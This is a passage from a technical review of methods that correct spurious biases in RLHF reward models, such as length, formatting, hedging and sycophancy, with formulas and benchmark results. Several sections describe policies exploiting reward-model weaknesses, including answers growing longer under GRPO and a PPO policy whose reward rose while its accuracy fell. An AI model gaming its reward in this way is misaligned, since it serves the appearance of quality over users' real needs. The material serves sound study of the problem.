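Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, but the weights can be reused on other models. Without new estimates, they raised the Hard score by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter version. The gain was only 2.8 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the weights partly depend on the kind of model that produced them.

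### Adding comparisons

Developers can also add new pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation to do this for the five features on which they had compared reward models with people. They took existing comparisons, generated versions of answers with more of a feature, labelled those versions as worse, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result. The chosen answer in each new pair has less of the feature, so rewarding the feature increases the loss.

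The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the altered answer fell more sharply, from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. This suggests that the models came closer to choosing altered answers as often as people did, but still often chose them in pairs where most people preferred the other answer.

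The labels are a likely source of error because they mark every altered version as worse, although people had preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models did. Training against structure could therefore move a model away from human judgement. Accuracy on RewardBench held steady. The two averages cover only the five targeted features, so they would not show a new reliance on any other feature, and they could mask a worse result on one of the five.

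In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to forcing quality and length to be independent, because users sometimes ask for a particular length. They want the reward model to treat length as something users can request in a prompt.

Reward models trained on OpenAssistant had an accuracy near 60% when the prompts were removed or replaced by unrelated ones, about the same as with the real prompts. They also preferred the same answer in more than 85% of cases, so they were making little use of the prompt. Length is a plausible explanation for their choices, since scores rose steeply with it and always choosing the longer answer would have given 59.8% accuracy. But the models could also have judged general fluency without reading the prompt.

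Their method, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. Take a chosen answer of 180 words. With "in 100 words or fewer" added to the prompt, the answer breaks the instruction, so it should score lower than it does on the original prompt. A rejected answer of 90 words satisfies the instruction, so it should score higher with it. Write $x^{-}$ for a prompt whose added instruction the answer breaks and $x^{+}$ for one whose instruction it follows. The loss is

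$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x^{-},y_c)\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x^{+},y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Both scores in each comparison are for the same answer, so a general bonus for length cancels out and cannot reduce the loss. Each term also penalises a shortcut that the other would allow. With only the first term, the reward model could succeed by giving a low score whenever the prompt contains a length instruction, which the second term penalises.

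Cai and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, adding length instructions to ordinary comparisons between two answers. The reward models quickly learned to follow the instructions, but their accuracy on content improved briefly and then declined. In slides for the 2026 conference presentation, Cai and colleagues report that the response-conditioned reward model outperformed ODIN and the other corrections they tested. Policies trained with a DPO version wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons on quality. The team expects the method to extend to other spurious features, but it targeted only length, and its results cover length and content quality but no spurious feature that training did not target.

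## Correcting a named feature after training

Retraining a reward model requires preference comparisons and computing power, and developers who downloaded their model may have little of either. They can still correct for a named feature by adjusting the activations that produce the score, the score itself, or the reward that the policy receives.

### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction charges the policy for length:

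$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is the price of 100 tokens in points of score. Lamparth and colleagues used this formula with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8 in their GRPO experiment, whose side effects a later section describes. Other developers charge per character, often 0.001 points each.

The right length penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. The usual penalty subtracts one point for 1,000 extra characters. One point is over a third of the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 for the AllenAI reward model, but less than a tenth of the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B.

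The effect of a length penalty also depends on the training method. If two answers have equal scores and equal probability under the reference policy, but one is $m$ tokens longer, then at the optimum of the penalised objective the longer answer is $e^{-\lambda m/(100\beta)}$ times as likely as the shorter one. With $\lambda=4$ and $\beta=0.02$, one extra token makes an answer $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times as likely.

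GRPO behaves differently because it divides by the standard deviation of scores within a group. Suppose the reward model gives the same score to four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive $\lambda$. The penalty matters only relative to the differences in the reward model's scores, so when those differences are small, length determines most of the update.

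*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with ordinary GRPO increased its average answer length on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

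A fixed price assumes that each extra word adds the same amount to the score. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the relationship from scored answers instead. They assume that the score is a sum,

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\big(c(x,y)\big),$$

where $c$ is the feature, $b$ is the bias it causes and $r^*$ is the score without that bias. If $r^*$ is unrelated to length, the average score at each length reveals $b$, up to a constant. The method estimates that average and subtracts it.

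For each answer, the method finds the answers closest to it in length and fits a straight line of score against length through them. Closer answers get more weight. For example, an answer at half the maximum distance has a weight of $(1-0.5^3)^3$, or 0.67. The method then reduces the weight of answers far from the fitted line and refits it, so that a few unusual scores don't distort the curve. This is locally weighted regression, and the version with reweighting is called LOWESS.

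Suppose the fitted scores are 1.0 at 500 characters, 2.5 at 1,500 and 3.0 at 3,000. The table compares the result with a penalty of 0.001 per character.

| Answer | Characters | Original score | Fitted score | After calibration | After fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| B | 1,500 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 3,000 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The reward model originally ranks C first. Both corrections put A first, but they rank the other two differently. The curve is nearly flat between 1,500 and 3,000 characters, so calibration subtracts little from C's score for its extra length, while the fixed penalty subtracts another 1.5 points.

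The method also needs enough answers at each length, and a bias that changes gradually with length. Its most demanding assumption is that longer answers are no better on average. In the earlier example of four answers with two or four correct points, a reward model that counted the points would give average scores of 2, 3 and 4 to answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. After calibration, the 100-word answer with two points and the 300-word answer with four would both score zero. The correction would have removed real information about quality from a reward model that had no length bias.

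The curve also pools answers to different prompts, and the scores for each prompt include a different arbitrary constant. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high constants, the higher scores will appear in the curve as an effect of length.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. Calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and answer length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. The 0.02 figure is partly a result of the method, because they fitted the calibration curve to the same answers on which they measured the correlation. Calibration also raised the average benchmark score by 2.9 points, or by 3.1 when they applied the fixed penalty first.

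Some of that gain comes from RewardBench itself, where the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time, so a correction that favours short answers does well. When the team multiplied the fitted curve by different constants before subtracting it, a constant of 1.4 gave the best average result, even though it overcorrects under the method's own assumption.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports a test on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the plainer style in Easy comparisons and the correct answer has it in Hard comparisons. Calibrating the reward model FsfairX raised its Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowered its Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. This reversed the bias, since the model now did better when the correct answer had the plainer style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. A second reward model, the 2-billion-parameter GRM, was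 nearly neutral after calibration, with 69.5% accuracy on Easy and 67.0% on Hard.

Calibrated scores helped in training. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX to label preference pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on them with DPO. Calibration raised the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, statistically adjusted for answer length, from 41.8% to 51.4%, and shortened its average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

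### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues correct the internal state that the reward model converts into a score. They collect states for answers with a feature, $h_i^+$, and without it, $h_j^-$, and take the difference between the two averages:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}.$$

This vector of length one is called a difference-of-means probe. For length, the two sets are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. For hedging, they are the same answers with and without the opening hedge. The correction then subtracts the part of each new state that lies along the probe:

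$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$, which is known as null-space projection. If the score is $w^\top h$ plus a constant, the projection changes it by $-\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$. Suppose $\alpha=1$, $w^\top p$ is 0.5, and $p^\top h$ is 4 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The verbose answer then loses 2 points and the concise one loses 0.5. If the reward model penalises verbosity, $w^\top p$ is negative and the same operation raises the verbose answer's score, whereas a fixed length penalty would make that model's bias worse.

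To remove several features, the team first makes the probes perpendicular by subtracting from each one its overlap with the earlier ones (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation). Otherwise the correction would subtract the shared part more than once.

#### Length and hedging

In the mathematics test, the older DeBERTa model's accuracy on long correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its 45.8% on short ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B had penalised long answers, and its accuracy on long correct answers rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. The probe also transferred to RewardBench 2, where DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The AllenAI model's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, as expected after removing a penalty on length.

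Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the hedging probe reduced this loss to about zero. The probe did not simply make the models favour hedging. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer more than 98% of the time, whether or not it had ranked the MMLU question correctly. After the correction, it did so 65.4% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 33.7% of the time on those it had ranked wrongly.

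#### Accuracy and the scale of the scores

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe alone, and by the same amount with the length, position and hedging probes combined. Of the four newer models, the AllenAI model lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9% with the length probe. Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrections do not significantly harm accuracy, but their test counts any loss smaller than 5 points as acceptable. That margin is generous, because the top five reward models on the public ranking were within about 5 points of one another.

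A correction can also shrink the gaps between reward scores without changing accuracy, and this affects policy training. With the combined probes, Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy stayed at 85.4%, but the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers shrank from 10.7 points to 5.5. At a fixed KL coefficient, this is roughly like doubling the penalty for leaving the reference policy. A policy trained on the corrected scores could therefore show less bias partly because it stayed closer to the reference policy.

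#### Calibration of expressed confidence

The team also removed the directions associated with the three confidence labels. The table shows how this changed the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and its accuracy.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
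| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed most of it for the two Llama-based models, whose preference for confident labels had carried information about accuracy. The best projection strength therefore differs between reward models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

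#### Failure on agreement with users

The same method failed for agreement with users. Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that matched or contradicted a user's suggestion. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced the rate at which Skywork-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions from 30.5% to 17.7%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, correct suggestions helped it 16.0% of the time, down from 35.9%. In mathematics, the AllenAI model got worse on both measures. It followed wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and correct ones helped it 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

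A further test suggests why. The team trained linear classifiers on the models' internal states and measured the chance that a classifier would score a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. For distinguishing verbose from concise answers in the AllenAI model, this chance was 0.996, and it fell to 0.509 after the team removed one direction. For distinguishing agreement with right users from agreement with wrong users, it was only 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models before any removal. If both kinds of agreement lie largely along the same direction, a projection cannot remove one and keep the other. A single direction did not always capture length either, since the figure for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B was still 0.770 after the team removed one.

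### Choosing which directions to remove

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave the internal state alone and change the weights $w$ that convert it into a score. They train an encoder with one output for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each attribute, they compute the direction $C$ in which the internal state varies with that output, and edit the weights:

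$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

Their formula adds a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability. With $\lambda=1$, it gives the same scores as a full projection along $C$. For each attribute, the team chooses the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a set amount.

For a new dataset, the method ranks attributes by how strongly the score varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This step needs answers and scores but no preference labels, so it cannot distinguish attributes that should affect the score from those that should not. If the confident answers in a dataset are also the correct ones, confidence may rank high and the method may remove a useful signal.

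Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and 18.0 points on a set of human votes where style and preference conflict. A reward model with a reversed style bias would also do well on such comparisons. On a third benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, accuracy rose by 6.9 points.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO. With the original reward model, the average answer from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, answers averaged 285 words, and a Claude Sonnet 5 judge rated them higher for quality (4.53 versus 4.29 out of 10) and lower for verbosity and sycophancy. For a Llama policy, verbosity and sycophancy also fell, while quality was essentially unchanged. Verbosity and sycophancy are both on the method's list of seven attributes, so these ratings don't measure its effect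 on features outside its design.

### Holding neurons at their median

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, from April 2026, presents CIRM, a method that intervenes earlier in the network. It targets five format features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap (the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the prompt).

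The researchers run the reward model on 500 comparisons from RewardBench and record every neuron's activation at the last token. For each feature, they select the $k$ neurons with the most positive correlation and the $k$ with the most negative. A search over 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations sets $k$ for each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method replaces those neurons' activations with their medians over the 500 comparisons. Writing $m^*$ for the medians, the comparison between two answers becomes

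$$r(x,y_1;\,m^*) - r(x,y_2;\,m^*).$$

The selected neurons form a causal path from the answer to the score, and fixing their values blocks that path. This isolates the bias only if those neurons carry the spurious features and little else. The method selects neurons by correlation on natural answers, so it could select a neuron that responds to thoroughness as a length neuron.

CIRM made only small changes. Its search selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer was better, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, compared with 86.0% after calibration for length. The paper emphasises that CIRM avoids the trade-off between Easy and Hard comparisons, but it corrected FsfairX so little that there was little to cause a trade-off. On RM-Bench, GRM's Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and its Easy accuracy fell by only half a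 point.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of formatted and plain answers to choose which parts of a reward model's internal state to suppress. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting and produced plain versions with the same words. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an internal state into many components with only a few active at once, to find components that were consistently more active for the formatted versions. They then set the top ten to zero. Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on average across six reward models, while overall performance held steady. The method needs an autoencoder that reproduces the reward model's states well. Even in the early layers, where it worked best, passing states through the autoencoder changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points.

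### Data, combinations and assumptions

The table compares the fixed penalty and calibration with the probe and CIRM, which both require access to the reward model's internals.

| Correction | Data needed | Several features at once | Assumed form of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None, except to choose the price | Possible, with a price for each | A straight line with a known slope |
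| Calibration | A few hundred scored answers or more | Tested for length with Markdown | A smooth curve, with quality unrelated to the feature |
| Probe projection | About 500 questions per dataset, answered with and without the feature | Yes, after making the probes perpendicular | One direction, or a few, in the final internal state |
| CIRM | 500 comparisons, with each feature measured | Yes, five together | A limited set of neurons that carry the feature |

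Corrections can be combined, but they do not always combine well. When Huang and colleagues calibrated for length and Markdown together, the average gain on RewardBench was 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 for length alone. They suggest that the two features may be correlated, which their method does not handle. CIRM targets paragraph breaks, yet accuracy fell for both reward models on pairs where the better answer had fewer breaks. Its researchers suspect that the five interventions interact.

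### Off-target measurements

Huang and colleagues tested length-calibrated policies on eight general benchmarks. Calibration reduced the losses that DPO had caused, but the benchmarks measure capability, not other biases. Fein and colleagues measured how each probe affects its own bias and general accuracy, but not how it affects other biases, such as how the length probe affects the penalty for hedging.

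*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports the most direct off-target measurements. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with DPO on pairs labelled by GRM, with and without each correction, and counted all five features in its answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The table gives averages per answer for four of the features.

| Labels used in training | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
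|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,323 | 7.8 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Original GRM | 1,538 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| GRM with length penalty | 1,194 | 7.6 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| GRM with length calibration | 1,446 | 8.4 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| GRM with CIRM | 1,511 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 20.1 |

Both length corrections reduced bold text and paragraph breaks, which they did not target, but increased exclamation marks. The length penalty raised exclamation marks from 0.33 per 1,000 characters with the original GRM to 0.55. CIRM, which targets exclamation marks, avoided the increase.

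The policies trained on the corrected labels used more exclamation marks, although those labels favoured exclamation marks less than the original ones did. In pairs where the two answers had different numbers of exclamation marks, the original GRM preferred the answer with more of them 67.6% of the time. This fell to 59.0% with the length penalty and 66.3% with calibration.

This evidence is limited because the paper gives one average per setting with no margin of error, and because exclamation marks did not increase when FsfairX supplied the labels. The measures of quality also disagree. With the length penalty on GRM, Gemma's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 58.8% to 61.5%, while its ordinary win rate fell from 57.2% to 50.0% and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.84. The length penalty either improved the policy with a side effect or replaced one bias with another,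 depending on which of these measures one takes as the true reward.

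## Training for robustness without naming the feature

Every correction described so far requires someone to choose which feature to correct. Several research groups have tried to avoid that choice by training the reward model to respond to what makes an answer good, hoping it will then ignore everything else. These methods target no specific feature, so every spurious feature on the panel is off-target.

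### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced robust reward model training, which later studies often use as a comparison. In its causal graph, an annotator's choice $C$ between two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to a prompt $X$ can depend on two quantities. The contextual signal $S$ depends on the prompt and both answers, and represents how much better one answer addresses the prompt. The artifact $A$ depends only on the answers, and covers length, formatting and stock phrases. The reward model's score should depend on $S$ but not on $A$.

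Ordinary comparisons cannot always reveal whether $A$ affects the choice. If $S$ and $A$ rise and fall together perfectly, a preference for either one fits the data equally well. The guarantee therefore rests on a rule that holds if artifacts have no effect:

$$A \perp C \mid S.$$

In words, once we know $S$, the artifact gives no further information about the choice. The team adds comparisons that obey this rule. They shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four answers written for other prompts. They label each of the prompt's own two answers as better than each of the four borrowed ones, which makes eight new pairs. They label any two borrowed answers as tied, which makes six more. Even the answer that annotators rejected is labeled as better than a borrowed one, because the team assumes it was at least an acceptable reply.

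The borrowed answers come from the same pool as the others, so they are just as long and as heavily formatted on average. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 60% of the original comparisons. It will be longer in only about half of the eight new comparisons made from each, which brings the overall share down to $(0.6 + 8\times0.5)/9$, or 51%. In practice, the team kept only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the dataset from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

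Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. With best-of-64 selection, the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. A DPO policy trained on the new model's labels also wrote shorter answers, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the tied pairs lowered that rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the pairs with a winner. The reward model's training did not single out length, so the shift to shorter answers is an off-target improvement.

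Liu, Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes the effect of $A$, but the proof concerns the labels of the added pairs, and a reward model can fit all of those labels and keep its bias. Suppose it gives every off-topic answer 0 points, and every on-topic answer 10 points plus one per 100 words. Two answers borrowed from other prompts then tie, the prompt's own answers beat borrowed ones, and the longer of two on-topic answers still scores higher. The shorter policy outputs suggest that the trained network did not simply learn this rule, but the added data does not exclude it.

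The graph also defines artifacts as independent of the prompt. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so agreement belongs to $S$ and the guarantee does not cover it.

### Rewriting answers along named qualities

A borrowed answer fails in every respect at once, so it teaches a reward model little about accuracy or clarity in particular. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to make finer comparisons. Their method, CROME, divides the properties of an answer into causal attributes, which determine its true reward, and spurious ones, which may be numerous and unknown. The team names only the causal ones:

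1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and names five attributes that matter for answering that prompt. It also gives them importance weights, which the training loss does not use.
2. For each attribute, it lists elements of an answer that would strengthen or weaken it.
3. It rewrites the chosen answer to make one attribute much worse, and the rejected answer to make one attribute much better. It does this for every attribute, with instructions to preserve everything else.
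4. A language model checks whether each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else, and the team discards those that fail.

These rewrites provide the causal augmentations, in which the original is preferred to its degraded version and the upgraded version is preferred to its original. To make the neutral augmentations, the team takes two answers to one prompt, either originals or rewrites, places them under an unrelated prompt and labels them as tied.

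A rewrite that improves clarity may also make the answer longer, and a reward model could learn to reward the length. Neutral pairs discourage this by placing both answers under an unrelated prompt, where neither is useful, and labeling them a tie.

#### One prompt, step by step

The paper's example is a user's request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer has a table with rows for greenhouse gases and land use, an explanation of how each causes warming, and a note that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a similar table without the explanations and ends by referring to a "Table 1" that does not exist. This table shows one rewrite for each attribute.

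| Attribute (weight) | Rewrite | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.30) | The chosen answer now claims that the gases make the sky brighter | Original |
| Completeness (0.25) | The rejected answer gains an example about deforestation and a note on other causes | Rewrite |
| Clarity (0.20) | The chosen answer loses its explanations of how warming occurs | Original |
| Format (0.15) | The chosen answer loses its table | Original |
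| Conciseness (0.10) | The chosen answer gains filler and repetition | Original |

Nine of the ten rewrites passed the check. The one that failed was a shortened version of the rejected answer that had also lost its table header. To make a neutral pair, the team could put the chosen answer and its wordier version under a question about poaching eggs and label them as tied.

The list of causal attributes in this example includes format and conciseness. Format is relevant here because the user asked for a table. But the method supposedly names no surface features, and listing these two attributes in effect builds in a judgment about formatting and length.

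The chosen answer also wrongly states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. The clarity rewrite removed that sentence along with the correct explanations, and the label marks the rewrite as worse, so the reward model learns to score the version with the error higher.

#### The loss

Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two answers' scores. Pairs with a winner, whether original or causal, contribute the Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, with the winner's score first. Tied pairs contribute

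$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, which the team set to 1. This is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. It has its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward wide gaps, but the text makes the intention clear.)

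The team started with about 60,000 comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They filtered the new pairs as in RRM, keeping those that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, and ended with about 3.5 times as many comparisons.

#### Results on RewardBench and reWordBench

The table shows the accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows accuracy on reWordBench, the benchmark of reworded RewardBench pairs, which the team rebuilt because its creators had not released it.

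| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| CROME | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

CROME's advantage over RRM on RewardBench comes mainly from the safety category. RRM did better on Chat-Hard, which contains pairs designed to mislead. The team also trained pairwise models, which read both answers together and pick one. Among these models, CROME scored 87.8% on RewardBench and 72.7% on reWordBench, compared with 82.5% and 64.7% for RRM. CROME did better than the baselines on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording.

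A reward model can score higher on reworded pairs because it is more accurate overall, so the drop in accuracy caused by rewording is a better measure of robustness. For the Bradley–Terry models, this drop (the gap between the last two columns) is 17.7 points with ordinary training, 17.8 with RRM and 15.7 with CROME. For the pairwise models, it is 21.3, 17.9 and 15.1. These figures are rough because the two averages weight the categories differently. They suggest that CROME makes rankings more stable, but that much of its improvement on reWordBench is a gain in accuracy that also appears on the original pairs.

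Some of that gain in accuracy may come from Gemini's knowledge. Each causal pair reflects Gemini's judgment of what makes an answer better, which neither comparison method used. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma 3 27B, the pairwise model's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as evidence for the causal method itself. An equal number of ordinary comparisons labelled by Gemini would be a stronger control.

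In best-of-N selection on prompts from RewardBench, with 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%. On harmful prompts, selecting from more answers made the outputs less safe with both CROME and the ordinary reward model, though the increase in successful attacks was smaller with CROME. As the number of answers rose from 2 to 32, the attack success rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME.

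### Separating the reward model's internal state

The remaining methods need no list of qualities. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the internal state $h$ that a reward model converts into a score. In their method, CausalRM, an encoder turns $h$ into a causal part $z^c$ and a non-causal part $z^n$, and the score depends only on $z^c$. The encoder minimises

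$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K_c + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 K_n - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. $K_c$ and $K_n$ are KL divergences that limit how much information each part can carry. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding $h$ from both parts, and penalizing it prevents the encoder from discarding information. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second scoring head that predicts the annotators' choices from $z^n$. The head learns to reduce this loss while the encoder learns to increase it, so $z^n$ ends up with as little information about the choices as possible.

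If annotators prefer long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the last term of this objective pushes length out of $z^n$ and the first term favours keeping it in $z^c$, where it affects the score. The loss classifies information by whether it predicts choices, and both quality and bias predict them. Only the limit on $z^c$ works against a spurious feature, and only when the feature predicts choices too weakly to justify the space it takes.

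Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that their reward model relied less on surface features. In mathematics, its average score for correct solutions hardly varied with length, while the other reward models scored long ones lower. For dialogue, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, then tested on pairs where the phrase appeared at random in 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. They call this a test of sycophancy, but the phrase is a fixed opening unrelated to whether the answer agrees with the user.

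The table includes InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the internal state without splitting it. The last column gives the accuracy of PPO policies trained using separate models for mathematics. Their accuracy before PPO was 66.9%.

| Reward model | Accuracy on dialogue pairs | Change with the planted phrase (points) | Policy accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | −11.4 | 67.8% |
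| InfoRM | 70.8% | −4.0 | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | −1.7 | 74.0% |

InfoRM achieved about three quarters of CausalRM's improvement on the planted phrase, so limiting information probably accounts for most of that improvement. But the policy trained against InfoRM lost 19 points of accuracy while its reward scores kept rising, so robustness to the planted phrase did not stop the policy from exploiting some other weakness in the reward model.

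### Reweighting comparisons as training proceeds

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the ordinary reward model and change how much each comparison counts. Before training, they apply rules to each chosen answer that neutralise its formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases while keeping its main content. During training, they regularly check how these edits affect the current reward model's score gap $m$ between the chosen and rejected answers. The sensitivity $s$ of a comparison is the average size of the change in $m$, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the rejected answer win. The comparison then has the weight

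$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

If the gap is 1.0 and two edits change it to 0.9 and 0.6, the average change is 0.25 and the weight is 0.75. If they change it to 0.2 and −0.2, the average change is 1.0 and the weight falls to the minimum. The edited answers are never used as training examples.

The formula measures changes in raw score points, so its weights depend on the scale of the scores. An edit that shrinks a gap from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a weight of 0.9, while one that shrinks a gap from 5 to 4 gives 0.1, although both remove a fifth of the gap. Bradley–Terry training keeps widening the gaps, so later in training the method may give little weight to clear-cut comparisons merely because their gaps are large.

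With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on Hard comparisons and from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal ones, where the styles match. It stayed at about 91% on Easy ones. This is better than most corrections for a named feature, which tended to lose about as much on Easy as they gained on Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points on Hard and 1.4 on Normal. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, at 68.0% compared with 67.9%.

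Updating the sensitivities continually during training raised overall accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1%, but calculating them only once, before training, lowered it to 66.4%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so measuring its response to the edits does little to identify which comparisons will later teach it shortcuts.

DynaCF belongs only partly in this group of methods. It does not require anyone to decide which comparisons are biased, but its editing rules name formatting, verbosity, tone and stock phrases. Its main results are on RM-Bench, which varies verbosity and formatting, so they concern features that the rules already targeted.

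### Reconstructing what the prompt asked for

A reader can usually infer the question from a good answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) base a training signal on this in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They assume that the internal representation of an answer is a sum, $f(w) + g(z)$, where $w$ is the intent of the prompt and $z$ contains artifacts that are independent of it. For each of 20,000 prompts, they collect four answers, three of them from different language models, and train a decoder to predict the prompt's representation from the representation of each answer. The four answers share the intent but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use the intent and ignore the style.

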